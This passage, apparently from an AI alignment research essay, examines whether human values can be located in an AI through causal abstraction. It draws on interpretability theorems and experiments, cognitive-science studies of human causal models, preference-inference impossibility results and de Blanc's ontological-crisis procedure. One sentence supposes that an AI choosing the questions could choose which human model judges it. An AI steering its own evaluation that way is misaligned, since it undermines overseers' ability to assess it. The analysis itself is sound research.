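2. Let φ put that number in both new coordinates, so that state 3 becomes (3, 3). The first coordinate belongs to D, and the second is spare.
3. Read D from the code number. It is 0 for code 3, and 1 for the others.
4. Deal with the swaps. If the base is state 1 and the source is state 3, the result is (3, 1), which no ordinary run produces. In the owner's model, D is now 0 and the screen is blank. So let φ⁻¹ send (3, 1) to an unused hidden state that blanks the screen, such as h1 = 0.9 and h2 = 0.1. Do the same for the other eleven mixed pairs, choosing a different hidden state for each.
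5. Extend φ to all other values of h1 and h2 in any way that keeps it reversible.

The network now passes every test for D. But it would pass for other variables too. Suppose somebody believes that a ghost lives in the vault, and that its mood G is good (1) if a thief and a bolt are both present or both absent, and bad (0) otherwise. On this theory, the screen goes blank when a thief enters and the ghost is in a bad mood. This model gives the right screen for all four inputs:

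| Thief (T) | Bolt (K) | Code | D | G | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To match G, we keep the code numbers and change only how we read them and where φ⁻¹ sends the mixed pairs. For example, the pair (2, 4) comes from a base run that has both a thief and a bolt and a source run that has only the bolt. In the owner's model, D is 1 and the screen should show the diamond. In the ghost model, G is 0 and there is a thief, so the screen should be blank. Each model's φ⁻¹ sends (2, 4) to a hidden state that produces the correct screen for that model.

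A larger network requires the same steps for each layer that contains a variable. The ordinary states and their mixtures are countable, but the hidden states that lead to any given answer form a continuum, so an unused one is always available.

### How far the theorem reaches

"Any network maps to any algorithm" is a fair summary of the theorem only with some restrictions, one being that the algorithm must give the same answers as the network. The owner's model doesn't do this in the full vault, where a picture can keep a diamond on the screen after the real one is stolen, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a match there. It would guarantee one if the owner learned about pictures and corrected the equation for the screen. The theorem also doesn't cover hidden values that no input could produce, which the stricter definitions of abstraction require testing.

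The theorem shows that a map exists, but not that anyone could find it or that a map learned from some inputs would work on others. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting, because it relies on complete knowledge of the network and its hidden states. The map also isn't unique. In the example, many hidden states blank the screen, and φ⁻¹ could send (3, 1) to any of them. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point about alignments between causal models in general.

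Sutter and colleagues wrote about interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, rather than human values, but their result matters for anyone who hopes to find a variable that people value inside an AI. Someone who cared about the ghost's mood could find a perfect match for it in a network that only copies two inputs. So if every recarving is allowed, a match is not evidence that the variable corresponds to anything.

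A match of this kind would also be little use to the vault's owner. The map computes D by using the code number to identify the input and then applying the owner's equation. The AI contributes only a record of its input, so if the owner's equation is wrong about some input, the map's value for D is wrong too. Setting D would not help either. If a thief has come through an open door and an engineer forces D to 1, the network moves to a hidden state that the map's designer chose only because it puts a diamond on the screen.

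### Experiments on trained and untrained networks

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be learned in practice. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is how often the network's answer matches the algorithm's after a swap. They compared maps that leave the network's units as they are, linear maps equivalent to rotations, and reversible neural networks, which can compute complicated nonlinear functions.

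One experiment used the matching task with two pairs of objects, each object a list of four numbers. The network had three hidden layers of 16 units and was more than 99% accurate. The maps were trained on 1.28 million swaps and tested on 10,000 others. For an algorithm that compares each pair separately, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. An earlier study had found the same pattern, which suggests that the comparisons happen in the early layers. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex maps scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

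One algorithm, which copies the first object and computes the answer from the copy, was harder to match. All three kinds of map scored about 50% on it, no better than guessing, although the network's activations seem to identify the first object. A nonlinear map could fit over 99% of the swaps when there were only 1,000 to learn, but at most 55% of the full training set. Sutter and colleagues think their maps were too small for the complicated function the theorem requires.

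The other main experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was indirect object identification. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, for example, the model should complete the sentence with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, recording whether the two names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear maps reached 100% IIA on randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models had lower IIA after training than before it.

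A model with random weights can't do the task, so the map must be doing the task instead. The model's activations still contain the sentence, and a flexible map can compute the order of the names from them, then select activations that lead to the right name.

Maps needed less flexibility as training progressed. The largest model began to succeed at the task around training step 3,000. A nonlinear map with eight layers was almost perfect at every stage. Maps with one or two layers became perfect later in training, and linear maps were nearly perfect only when training was complete. This suggests that training brings the variable into a form that simple maps can find. Sutter and colleagues find this interpretation tempting but say they can't justify it formally. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have been doing part of the task.

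### Which maps to allow

Most replies to the theorem try to exclude the kind of map that its proof relies on. One option is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This works in the small vault network, where rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees gives a coordinate proportional to h1 − h2, the only quantity the screen depends on. Swapping this coordinate gives the right screen for D in every case.

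No linear map works for the ghost. In a run with both a thief and a bolted door, h1 − h2 is 0. Swapping in G from a run with only the bolt, or from one with only the thief, must blank the screen, so each swap must raise h1 − h2 by more than 0.5. If the map is linear, swapping in G from a run with neither thief nor bolt raises h1 − h2 by the sum of those two increases, which is more than 1, so the screen goes blank. But the ghost's mood is good in that run, so the screen should still show the diamond.

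Linear maps are also plausible for trained networks. Geiger and colleagues report that for a network trained on the matching task, no grouping of the original units gave the expected algorithm, but a rotation did. They add that later parts of a network can easily use information in linear form, which is a reason to expect trained networks to represent it that way. But restricting the maps to linear ones isn't a complete safeguard, because Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found spurious matches with linear maps too.

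Another option is to require the map to work on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps for the mango task on sentences with entirely new names, IIA was low. The small vault network shows why this test is useful. Suppose a thief comes when the bolt is seven-tenths of the way across, so K = 0.7. The network shows a diamond because h1 − h2 is only 0.3, and the rotated coordinate correctly gives D = 1. The map based on code numbers has no code for this state, so any value it gives for D is accidental.

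Geiger and colleagues appeal to generalisation in their reply to the theorem. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some recarving can match to it, just as they accepted the second circuit for the matching task. They compare the theorem to proofs that any agent which performs well enough must contain a model of its environment. People usually welcome those proofs, even though the proofs also place no restriction on how the model maps to the agent's internals.

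An implementation may still explain little, in their view, because we almost always want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, not just understand a fixed list of behaviours. A child who compares smiling and frowning faces by the obvious procedure should also be able to compare arrows that point up or down. If the child can't, we would conclude that the procedure was narrower than we thought. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how language models would handle changed versions of a task.

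This is a good reply for explaining a network's behaviour. It is less complete for finding a variable that someone values, because testing a match on new inputs requires knowing the right answers. The vault's owner can check the map on ordinary thefts, but not in the cases that matter most, where the owner can't tell whether the diamond is safe.

A penalty for complexity would allow nonlinear maps but prefer simple ones. Researchers have had a similar debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a variable from a network's activations. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable instead of reading it. To address this, researchers proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy alongside complexity, and choosing the probe with the shortest description. According to Sutter and colleagues, the debate was never resolved, and nobody has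 a principled way to balance accuracy against complexity.

The choice would be easier if networks always stored concepts linearly, but small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences don't. They encode a symbol by the direction of an activation and its position in the sequence by the activation's size. Some language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, although researchers disagree about whether these count as nonlinear. Geiger and colleagues knew of no causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. But nobody has shown that the variables people value most, such as another person's happiness, must be represented linearly in every future AI.

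If an AI represents a person's happiness nonlinearly, a search restricted to linear maps may miss it, but an unrestricted search can find a match even if the AI has no such variable. Comparing the trained network with an untrained one would help, because a map that works equally well on both is probably computing the variable itself. If the match needs a far simpler map in the trained network than in the untrained one, that is better evidence that the AI represents the variable.

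Even a perfect rule for choosing maps would exclude only the ghost. It would leave open the choice between S and V, because both are genuine variables of the AI. Evidence about a variable's history might help where structure doesn't. The name "Neptune" refers to a particular planet partly because astronomers gave it that name in 1846 and later speakers learned the name from earlier ones. Similarly, researchers could follow a network through training and record when each variable first appears and which examples produce it. A variable that appeared while the network was learning about thefts would be a better candidate for D than one that appeared while it was learning about camera images. This evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because later training can give an old variable a new use.

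## Do humans have a causal model that could be abstracted to?

So far we have stipulated the human's model, giving the vault's owner four variables, two equations, a belief about thieves and a utility. We have no such list for a real person, and we can't define an abstraction map until someone specifies the model it maps to.

### What someone would have to write down

An SCM that can guide decisions has five parts. There is some evidence to draw on for each of them, and each kind of evidence has a weakness:

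| Part | In the vault | Possible source | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and their ranges | T, K, D and C, each 0 or 1 | Verbal reports, and what people remember or forget | People drop whatever their current task doesn't need |
| Equations | D = 0 only for a thief and an unbolted door; C = D | Judgements about hypothetical cases | The answers contain systematic errors |
| Beliefs about inputs | A thief comes half the time | Probability estimates and bets | Bets also depend on what people want |
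| Allowed interventions | Bolting the door, removing the diamond, rigging the screen | Asking which actions the person can think through | An AI may invent others |
| Utility | D | Reports and choices | Choices also reflect mistakes |

Researchers could take a shortcut by training a network to predict what the person would say or choose, then questioning the network instead. It could answer far more questions than any person has time for. But if researchers use only the network's answers, those answers will have the same faults as human ones. If they look inside the network for the person's variables, they face the pointers problem again, because they have to find D in a network with its own ontology.

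### How well causal graphs fit human judgement

Psychologists have good reasons to describe people's thinking with causal graphs. People's inferences depend on which way the arrows point, and people know that intervening on something changes its effects and not its causes. While learning, they can control for alternative causes, and they use timing to work out what caused what. Bob Rehder's *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* (2025) reviews this evidence and also describes an error that more than a dozen studies have found.

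The error violates the Markov condition, which says that once we know a variable's direct causes in a causal graph, learning about other variables that it doesn't influence gives us no more information about it. Suppose that low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. If you already know that interest rates are low, learning that savings are high should not change your estimate of the deficit, but people raise their estimate anyway. Rehder (2014), in *Independence and dependence in human causal reasoning*, found such violations in five experiments and concluded that they sometimes come from careful thought, so haste can't fully explain them.

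Rehder and Zachary Davis explain the error with a model called the mutation sampler. To judge a probability, a person imagines a complete state of the system, moves from it to similar states, and notes how often the outcome occurs. With unlimited time, this would give the correct answer. But people imagine only a dozen or so states, and they start from one where the variables are consistent with each other, such as all present or all absent. This makes two effects of the same cause seem more closely linked than they are. In *Beyond Markov*, a bias of this kind fitted people's answers better than the idea that information leaks past the variable that should block it.

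The sampler also predicts when the error should disappear. In the 2025 experiment, 112 students learned about an invented system in which X causes Y1 and Y2, and each of these affects Z. Each student answered 32 probability questions with the causal relations still on the screen. When every cause made its effect more likely, learning that one Y was present raised the estimate for the other by 9.6 points out of 100, even though the students knew the state of X. For other students, one of the Ys prevented Z. No state then agreed with all four causal relations, so the sampler had no natural starting state. The error shrank to about 2.5 points, which was not distinguishable from zero, and an ordinary causal graph fitted these students' answers slightly better than the sampler.

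In some studies, the students probably did believe in a further cause that affects both Ys, such as the general health of the economy, which would make their answers correct for a larger graph. But this doesn't explain the 2025 result well, because the change was to a link between a Y and Z, and a hidden cause of both Ys should still have connected them.

This matters to anyone who tries to recover a person's SCM from their answers. Suppose the vault's owner has a screen and a scale, both slightly unreliable, and knows that the diamond is safe. If the owner still thinks a blank screen is more likely when the scale reads 0, a program that fits a graph to the owner's answers may draw an arrow from the scale to the screen. That model would predict that pressing on the scale changes the picture, which the owner doesn't believe. The program would do better to assume that the graph lacks this arrow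 and that the owner reasons with it imperfectly. Rehder could do this because the experimenters had taught the students the graph, but nobody knows the graph behind the rest of a person's beliefs.

### Which details people keep

Memory errors also give evidence about which variables people use. In *Learning what matters* (Shin and Gerstenberg, 2023), 482 people predicted whether an object would turn on a machine. The objects were cubes or cylinders, dark or light, and for most participants only one of these features mattered. After the last prediction, participants were unexpectedly asked which object they had just seen. *Constructing causal stories* (Shin, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives combined figures for the people who had done 16 rounds with one relevant feature. Only 45% chose the right object, while 30% chose the one that matched it in the relevant feature but not in the other. The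 preference for this error was statistically significant only among people who had not just seen whether the machine was on. People who had done two rounds, too few to learn the rule, remembered the object better.

In a second experiment, 359 people watched a cube slide down a ramp and predicted whether it would cross a finish line. It could stop at four places, two on each side of the line. For example, the cube's colour might determine the side and the ramp's colour the exact place. In a surprise test of the exact place, people mostly knew the side but often got the place wrong. When the cube had stopped next to the line and people chose a neighbouring place instead, about 90% of those errors were on the correct side. The pattern also appeared, more weakly, after only four rounds of practice, though the two researchers had expected none. When they moved the line for another group, so that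 both colours mattered, people confused different places, so the boundaries of their categories had moved with the task.

These errors don't require a causal model, since people might simply have associated red cubes with crossing. Shin and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 239 people who saw only still pictures from before and after. For half of them the ramp faced the finish line, and for the rest it faced away, yet the cube always ended up on the finish-line side. Everyone then had to predict what would happen with the ramp turned round:

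| Ramp during training | Cubes slide down | Something pushes cubes towards the line | The ramp drives cubes upwards | No consistent story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the line | 95 | 6 | 0 | 19 |
| Facing away | 7 | 27 | 45 | 40 |

Each number is how many people made predictions that fitted that story. A model that chose among the three stories and then simulated the physics matched the average answers closely (a correlation of 0.97, with 7 adjustable parameters). A model that only linked features to outcomes did almost as well overall (0.96, with 16 parameters), but it wrongly predicted that people trained with the ramp facing away would reverse their answers when it turned. This is good evidence that many people had a causal story in mind, but the stories varied. People who had seen the same kind of pictures split between two incompatible mechanisms, and the predictions of a third of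 that group fitted none of the three stories. The researchers wrote the stories, so the experiment can't show how people come up with them.

In *Building compressed causal models of the world*, Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) propose that people's causal models should be as compressed as possible, unless the missing information would help with a decision. In one of their six studies, 450 people each read about an invented mushroom, insect or rock. In the insect version, 70% of the larvae in a warm, dry tank grew blue wings, compared with 1% in a cold tank. Each reader was given one of three figures for a warm, humid tank: 70%, 85% or 98%. People then rated sentences for a summary. At 70%, where the extra detail (such as humidity) made no difference, they rated the simpler claim (that a warm tank causes blue wings) above the more detailed one (that a warm, humid tank does). At 85% the two ratings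 did not differ significantly, and at 98% people preferred the detailed claim.

Kinney and Lombrozo measure what a detail is worth by how much it improves decisions. If o is what the agent observes before acting and u is its utility, the value of observing the variables O is

VOI(O) = Σ_o P(o) max_a E[u | do(a), o] − max_a E[u | do(a)].

The loss from replacing O with a coarser set Ô is VOI(O) − VOI(Ô). In another of their studies, some people decided which headache pills a pharmacy should stock, and others decided which training programmes a company should require. In the pharmacy version, both types of Psylo help 1% of patients, type 2 Reptol helps 70%, and type 1 Reptol helps more than 80%. Suppose the four kinds of pill are equally common, and each correct decision about stocking one is worth 1. If the manager wants pills that help at least half of patients, the pharmacist can ignore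 the types and lose nothing. If the manager wants 80%, a pharmacist who ignores the types will be wrong about one kind of pill in four, losing 0.25 per decision on average. Across both versions, the 372 people who passed the comprehension checks rated the coarse and detailed claims similarly when the missing detail could not affect the decision, and preferred the detailed claim when it could. The results were similar when the 408 people who failed the checks were included.

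The detail in a person's claims is therefore a clue to their values as well as their beliefs. In *Tell me your (cognitive) budget, and I'll tell you what you value*, Kinney and Lombrozo compare the claim that living among many families increases bicycle purchases with the more detailed claim that living among many families in an affluent area increases them. Someone who makes the second claim may be signalling that affluence matters to them.

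An owner who only ever decides whether to bolt the door doesn't need a variable for pictures, so a model built from the owner's past decisions will leave it out. This omission becomes a problem for the abstraction proposal when an AI can hang pictures.

### Three difficulties for a single fixed model

If someone asked the owner whether a photograph could fool the camera, the owner might well add the missing variable on the spot. Kinney and Lombrozo assume that people have a "fragmented and revisable" picture of the world and build a definite model from it when a question requires one. The best formal repair is to replace the fixed SCM with a procedure that returns a small SCM for each question, and to give each small SCM its own abstraction map. Shin and colleagues describe a similar 2025 proposal by Wong and others, in which a language model turns a description of the task into a symbolic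 model and a separate program reasons with it.

The drawback is that the owner's model now depends on the question. If asked only about bolts and thieves, the owner builds a model in which a diamond on the screen means the diamond is safe, but a question about cameras leads them to build one in which it doesn't. An AI that chose the questions could therefore choose which model is used to judge it. Someone also has to make sure that "safe" means the same thing in every small model, or the owner's utility will change from one question to the next.

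Another difficulty is that an SCM has a fixed list of variables, while people think about a world where things come and go. Suppose the owner cares about each guard's safety, and the number of guards changes from night to night. A probabilistic program, which makes random choices as it runs, can represent this by drawing a number of guards, creating a safety variable for each, and applying the same equations to all of them. Every run produces an ordinary SCM, and an intervention overrides one step of the program. Programs can also represent movement through space, which causal graphs handle poorly, so Shin and colleagues used a physics simulator for their ramps.

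With programs, however, the abstraction map has to match objects as well as variables. It must specify which part of the AI's model corresponds to the third guard, even after another guard leaves. Checking the map is also harder, because no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always give the same results. Designers would have to restrict the programs or test only a sample of runs.

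Fragments can also contradict one another. The owner may trust the screen completely while watching it, and yet buy insurance against thieves who fool cameras. No single consistent SCM contains both beliefs. One could keep a separate model for each, give model k a weight w_k, and choose the action i with the highest value of

Σ_k w_k E_k[u_k | do(i)].

With the earlier figures, bolting the door has a value of 0.9 in both of the owner's models. Hanging the picture has a value of 1 in the model where the screen is reliable and 0.5 in the other, so its weighted value is 0.5 + 0.5w, where w is the weight on the first model. The AI should bolt the door unless w is above 0.8. But the owner has probably never thought about w, so it has to be set some other way, such as by what the owner would endorse on reflection. The calculation also assumes that utilities in the two models are on the same scale.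 A more cautious rule would allow only actions that are acceptable in every model, but the AI would then often do nothing.

The mutation sampler predicts that a person will give different answers to logically equivalent questions because they happen to imagine different states each time, so there is no reason to treat every such pair of answers as two models.

### Why behaviour alone can't settle the matter

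More observation would not remove these choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an AI that knows a person's environment perfectly and can predict what the person will do in every situation. The AI tries to split this behaviour, π, into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. A split fits the behaviour if p(R) = π.

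Any reward fits, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs π. The vault's owner, who bolts the door, could be any of the following:

| What the owner wants | How the owner plans |
|---|---|
| The diamond to be safe | Chooses the best action |
| The diamond to be stolen | Chooses the worst action |
| To do exactly what the owner does, for its own sake | Chooses the action with the most immediate reward |
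| Nothing | Behaves this way whatever the reward |

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. For a planner p, define −p as the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the account in which the owner wants the diamond stolen adds only two minus signs to the one in which the owner wants it safe. The last two accounts in the table are also simple, because a program for any account that fits can already compute the owner's behaviour, and a few more lines turn that behaviour into either account.

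Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible account is probably longer than these, because it has to specify how strong each human bias is in each situation. Their proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right answer had the shortest program.

The person's SCM is part of the planner, because false beliefs are among the mistakes the planner must contain. Behaviour therefore doesn't determine the SCM either. For example, a different owner, who knows about pictures, might hang one in front of the lens and leave the door unbolted. This owner may want the diamond safe and wrongly believe that pictures keep thieves away, or may understand pictures perfectly and only want the screen to look reassuring. An AI should bolt the door in the first case, but might as well leave it unbolted in the second.

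Looking inside the person could help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that she probably will, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read her algorithm, we could see whether it used the cards or his manner, and whether it called when her chance of winning was high or low. But we would have to know that the part labelled "chance of winning" represented that. Parts of a brain have no labels, so researchers would have to establish what each one represents, as they do with a neural network.

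What remains is to add assumptions that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as roughly rational and which rewards are plausible. A common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones. It rules out the owner who wants the diamond stolen, but it misreads systematic errors, since someone who makes the same mistake every day will seem to want the result. For recovering an SCM, several others would help:

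- People are mostly sincere and mostly right about what they care about.
- Their errors of reasoning follow a known process, such as the mutation sampler.
- Their values stay the same across tasks that call for different models.

Some of these seem easy to accept. Hardly anyone doubts that the owner who bolts the door and says "I want the diamond safe" does want that, and people regularly agree about each other's aims and mistakes. The theorem shows that such judgements rest on shared assumptions, which an AI would need too, but not that they are unreasonable. The assumptions give less guidance on whether an odd choice reflects a false belief or an unusual value. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people from different cultures explained the same behaviour differently, and in which the order of the questions changed what people said they valued.

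### The idealisation the proposal needs

To use causal abstraction, designers have to treat a person as having one consistent SCM for some range of decisions. Its variables must keep the same meaning across questions, and the person's utility must depend on them. When the person's judgements depart from the model, the designers must treat this as the person's mistake in applying it. That requires assumptions that the designers choose and the person might dispute.

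It is reasonable to treat a person as having a causal model when they are stocking headache pills or guarding a vault. The range of decisions is small, people reason well about interventions within it, and they can correct a model that someone shows them. For a person's whole outlook, designers would be building the model as much as discovering it, so even an exact abstraction might match a model that the person doesn't quite hold.

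The psychological evidence is also thinnest for the values that make the pointers problem hard. Participants in the memory experiments earned bonuses for correct predictions and kept the features that helped them predict. A stranger's happiness helps people predict almost nothing and affects few of their choices, so neither memory errors nor behaviour would reveal that someone has a variable for it. For values like this, the designers would have to rely mainly on what people say they care about.

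## What if neither model refines the other?

Even if the designers have settled on a human model that the person accepts, a causal abstraction may not exist. This is because τ requires the AI's ontology to refine the human's, meaning that the AI's variables must determine every distinction the person draws. This requirement can fail in several ways, which call for different responses.

### Depression and ghosts

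The mildest case is Demski's example of an AI that models only the symptoms of depression and the links between them. If the person would accept a rule such as "at least five of these nine symptoms", which is roughly how American psychiatrists diagnose depression, the AI can compute depression from the symptoms it already models. Its ontology then does refine the person's, and it only has to store one more variable.

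Interventions are harder to match. Someone who thinks of depression as a hidden condition expects a cure to relieve all the symptoms, and expects a sleeping pill to improve sleep and nothing else. In the AI's model, better sleep also improves mood, and better mood restores appetite. The rule gives depression a value in every state, but the two models predict different effects for the pill, so the person's model isn't a causal abstraction of the AI's under this rule. If the AI is right about the pill, the person would presumably want to know.

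The problem is worse if the person thinks of depression as something beyond its symptoms, which could be present even when every symptom is absent. Demski points out that anyone who takes a latent variable literally is committed to something like this, because the variable could in principle vary independently of the other variables. No rule about symptoms can define such a variable, and the AI has no evidence from which to estimate it.

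The AI's model has no details from which to compute anything about ghosts. How much that matters depends on the role ghosts play in the person's utility. If the utility is g + r, where g is the value of the ghosts' happiness and r is the value of everything else, the AI can ignore g because no action affects any ghost. A reader of Demski's post similarly argued that most of what people care about, such as protecting their families, doesn't depend on whether there are ghosts.

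Demski had made the example more difficult so that this answer wouldn't work. Suppose people explain honesty, diligence and not murdering their relatives as ways of keeping their ancestors' ghosts happy. Then r is nearly empty, and dropping g removes most of their morality. An AI could predict how they would react to learning the truth and serve the values they would have afterwards. But they don't trust that reaction, and would want help thinking it through. Another reader added that what people say about ghosts may not fully explain their behavior. If there are no ghosts, something else must explain why people light incense for them, such as conformity or a liking for incense, and some of those explanations may be values too.

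### A zone that straddles the vault door

Two models can also divide up the same real thing differently. Suppose the diamond is equally likely to be in any of six places in a row, with the vault door between places 3 and 4. The owner's variable D is 1 (inside) for places {1, 2, 3} and 0 (outside) for {4, 5, 6}. The AI tracks the diamond by radio, and its variable Z has three values, for the zones {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, so the middle zone has one place inside the vault and one outside.

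| | Inner zone {1, 2} | Middle zone {3, 4} | Outer zone {5, 6} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside {1, 2, 3} | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Outside {4, 5, 6} | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

The inner and outer zones settle D. In the middle zone, which has probability 1/3, D is a fair coin toss with an entropy of one bit. So

H(D | Z) = 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 bit.

D has one bit of entropy, and 1/3 of a bit remains once Z is known, so D and Z share 2/3 of a bit. Knowing D still leaves about 0.92 of Z's 1.58 bits, so neither variable refines the other.

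The two variables share two thirds of a bit, but any cruder variable that the owner and the AI could each compute must be constant. Suppose W is such a variable. The owner can't tell places 1, 2 and 3 apart, so W must have the same value in all three. The AI can't tell 3 from 4, so W has that value in 4 too. The owner can't tell 4, 5 and 6 apart, so W has the same value in all six places.

The common refinement of two ontologies contains every distinction found in either one. Here it has four groups, {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. The common coarsening keeps only what can be computed from each one alone, and here it is a single group of six. As *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) explains, this coarsening always exists and is unique up to relabelling, and every other variable that can be computed from each ontology alone is a function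 of it. Its entropy is called the Gács–Körner common information, introduced in 1973.

*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (2025) describes an easy way to find the common coarsening, which is to link a value of D to a value of Z whenever the two can occur together. The connected pieces of the resulting graph are the values of the common coarsening. In the vault, "inside" links to the inner and middle zones and "outside" links to the middle and outer ones, so all the values form one connected piece.

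More data of the same kind, such as a thousand vaults, would hardly help the owner and the AI. Gács and Körner asked how much information two sides could both extract per case if they saw a long series of independent cases and were allowed small errors. Csirmaz (2023), in *A short proof of the Gács-Körner theorem*, proves again that the answer is zero unless the table of joint probabilities splits into separate blocks.

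Still, a common information of zero understates how well the AI does, since it is right about D most of the time. If the diamond never stopped at place 4 and the other five places were equally likely, the middle zone would mean "inside" and the common information would be 0.97 bits. Any chance of place 4 brings it back to zero, just as a little noise did with the two copies of a coin toss. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014) mentions this discontinuity when contrasting common information with a better-behaved measure. At least while the AI only watches, it is more useful for the owner to know that a third of a bit remains uncertain than to know that there is no common variable.

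### Is cross-cutting a defect?

Even a good AI with better equipment might have a variable with a middle zone like this one. Philosophers of science have disagreed about a similar question. Thomas Kuhn held that two kinds in the same scientific vocabulary can overlap only if one contains the other, as mammals contain dogs. John Dupré argued against views of this sort, saying that good classifications serve different purposes and often cut across each other. For example, botanists long put garlic in the lily family, but that grouping is no use to a cook, who can classify garlic differently without making a mistake.

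Scientific categories can also cut across each other. Most enzymes are proteins, but some are made of RNA, and many proteins aren't enzymes. Biochemists need both categories, which suggests that cross-cutting isn't always a sign of error and that a very capable AI might well have excellent concepts that cut across ours. But a molecule's chemistry determines both whether it is a protein and whether it acts as an enzyme. People who expect minds to converge can therefore accept the cross-cutting and point to the shared detail underneath. They and their critics would then disagree about whether such detail always exists and whether an AI could use it.

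### Four remedies

The obvious remedy is to ground both models in a more detailed one. A record of the six places determines both D and Z, but the four groups of the common refinement are enough. Stuart Armstrong has a general construction of this kind. According to *Examining Armstrong's category of generalized models*, a comparison of two world models is essentially a relation between their possible worlds, and it gives rise to an underlying model that has the features of both. The owner's two worlds and the AI's three make six combinations, and the four that the relation allows are the four groups of the common refinement. According to the post, the comparison assumes that both models describe the same external world.

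The AI can't determine whether the diamond is at place 3 or place 4 just by writing down the underlying model. It also needs a second receiver, or data that it has stored but ignored. There may also be no agreed lowest level of description. Even temperature, the standard example of a quantity grounded in molecular detail, depends on a choice about which molecular states to group together, and physical theories for different scales don't always fit together smoothly.

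A simpler remedy is a probabilistic map, which gives the probability that D is 1 instead of a value for D. That probability is 1 in the inner zone, ½ in the middle and 0 in the outer. The AI then maximises expected utility. This works as long as half the diamonds in the middle zone are at place 3, but the AI's own actions can change that. Suppose the effort of moving the diamond to the inner zone reduces utility by 0.6, and moving it to the middle zone takes no effort. The AI compares 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 with 0.5 and chooses the middle zone. If its robot arm reaches in from outside and always drops the diamond at the first place in the zone, the diamond ends up at place 4 and the owner gets 0. The probability of ½ was right only for diamonds that had arrived there by chance, and total cholesterol failed as a guide to diet for the same reason.

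The designers could instead add D to the AI's model alongside Z. Kuhn thought that the terms of an abandoned theory, such as "phlogiston" in old chemistry, may have no translation into modern ones, but that a historian can still learn to use them, much as a person becomes bilingual. An AI might learn "inside the vault" in the same way. But if it copies the owner's equations for D, it also copies the owner's mistakes, and if it learns from the owner's verdicts, it may learn to predict the verdicts rather than D. If it learns from a new instrument that separates place 3 from place 4, this remedy amounts to the first one.

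Finally, the AI can report that no translation exists, though it needn't do so everywhere. In the vault it could report "inside", "outside" or "no translation", and whenever it answered "inside" or "outside" it would be right. It could also avoid plans that leave the diamond in the middle zone, or ask the owner about them. This is close to the graceful failure that Demski wants. But an AI that demanded an exact match would probably report "no translation" for nearly every human concept, and one that tolerated small errors would need someone to decide how small.

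Making a new observation seems clearly the best choice where possible, because it removes the ambiguity. Otherwise, reporting "no translation" is safer than reporting an average for anything the AI can influence. Averages are more defensible for quantities the AI only forecasts.

### De Blanc's procedure

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) is the most explicit early attempt at a probabilistic map. An ontological crisis happens when an agent replaces its ontology and its goal is no longer defined. In de Blanc's example, an agent's goal is to keep a region at some temperature, which it understands through the movement of atoms, but it then adopts quantum physics, where atoms aren't clearly defined objects. For a human and an AI, the human's model corresponds to the old ontology and the AI's to the new one.

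The procedure works like this:

1. Write both ontologies as finite-state models with the same actions and the same sensor readings. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a hidden state, and that state produces a reading. A matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of moving between states under action x, and a matrix A holds the probabilities of the readings. Subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new.
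2. Look for two matrices of probabilities, φ from new states to old ones and φ⁻¹ from old to new. Despite its name, φ⁻¹ needn't be an exact inverse.
3. Check whether each model can simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting there and translating back should agree with predicting in the new model, so φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ should be close to T₁ˣ for every action. Likewise, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ should be close to T₀ˣ.
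4. Check the readings in the same way. A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ to A₀.
5. Measure each mismatch by KL divergence, add them all up, and adjust φ and φ⁻¹ to make the total as small as possible.
6. Give each new state the average utility of the old states that φ assigns to it, weighted by their probabilities.

(The formula that de Blanc prints has an extra factor in the terms for readings, which the sizes of the matrices rule out. Step 4 follows his description in words.)

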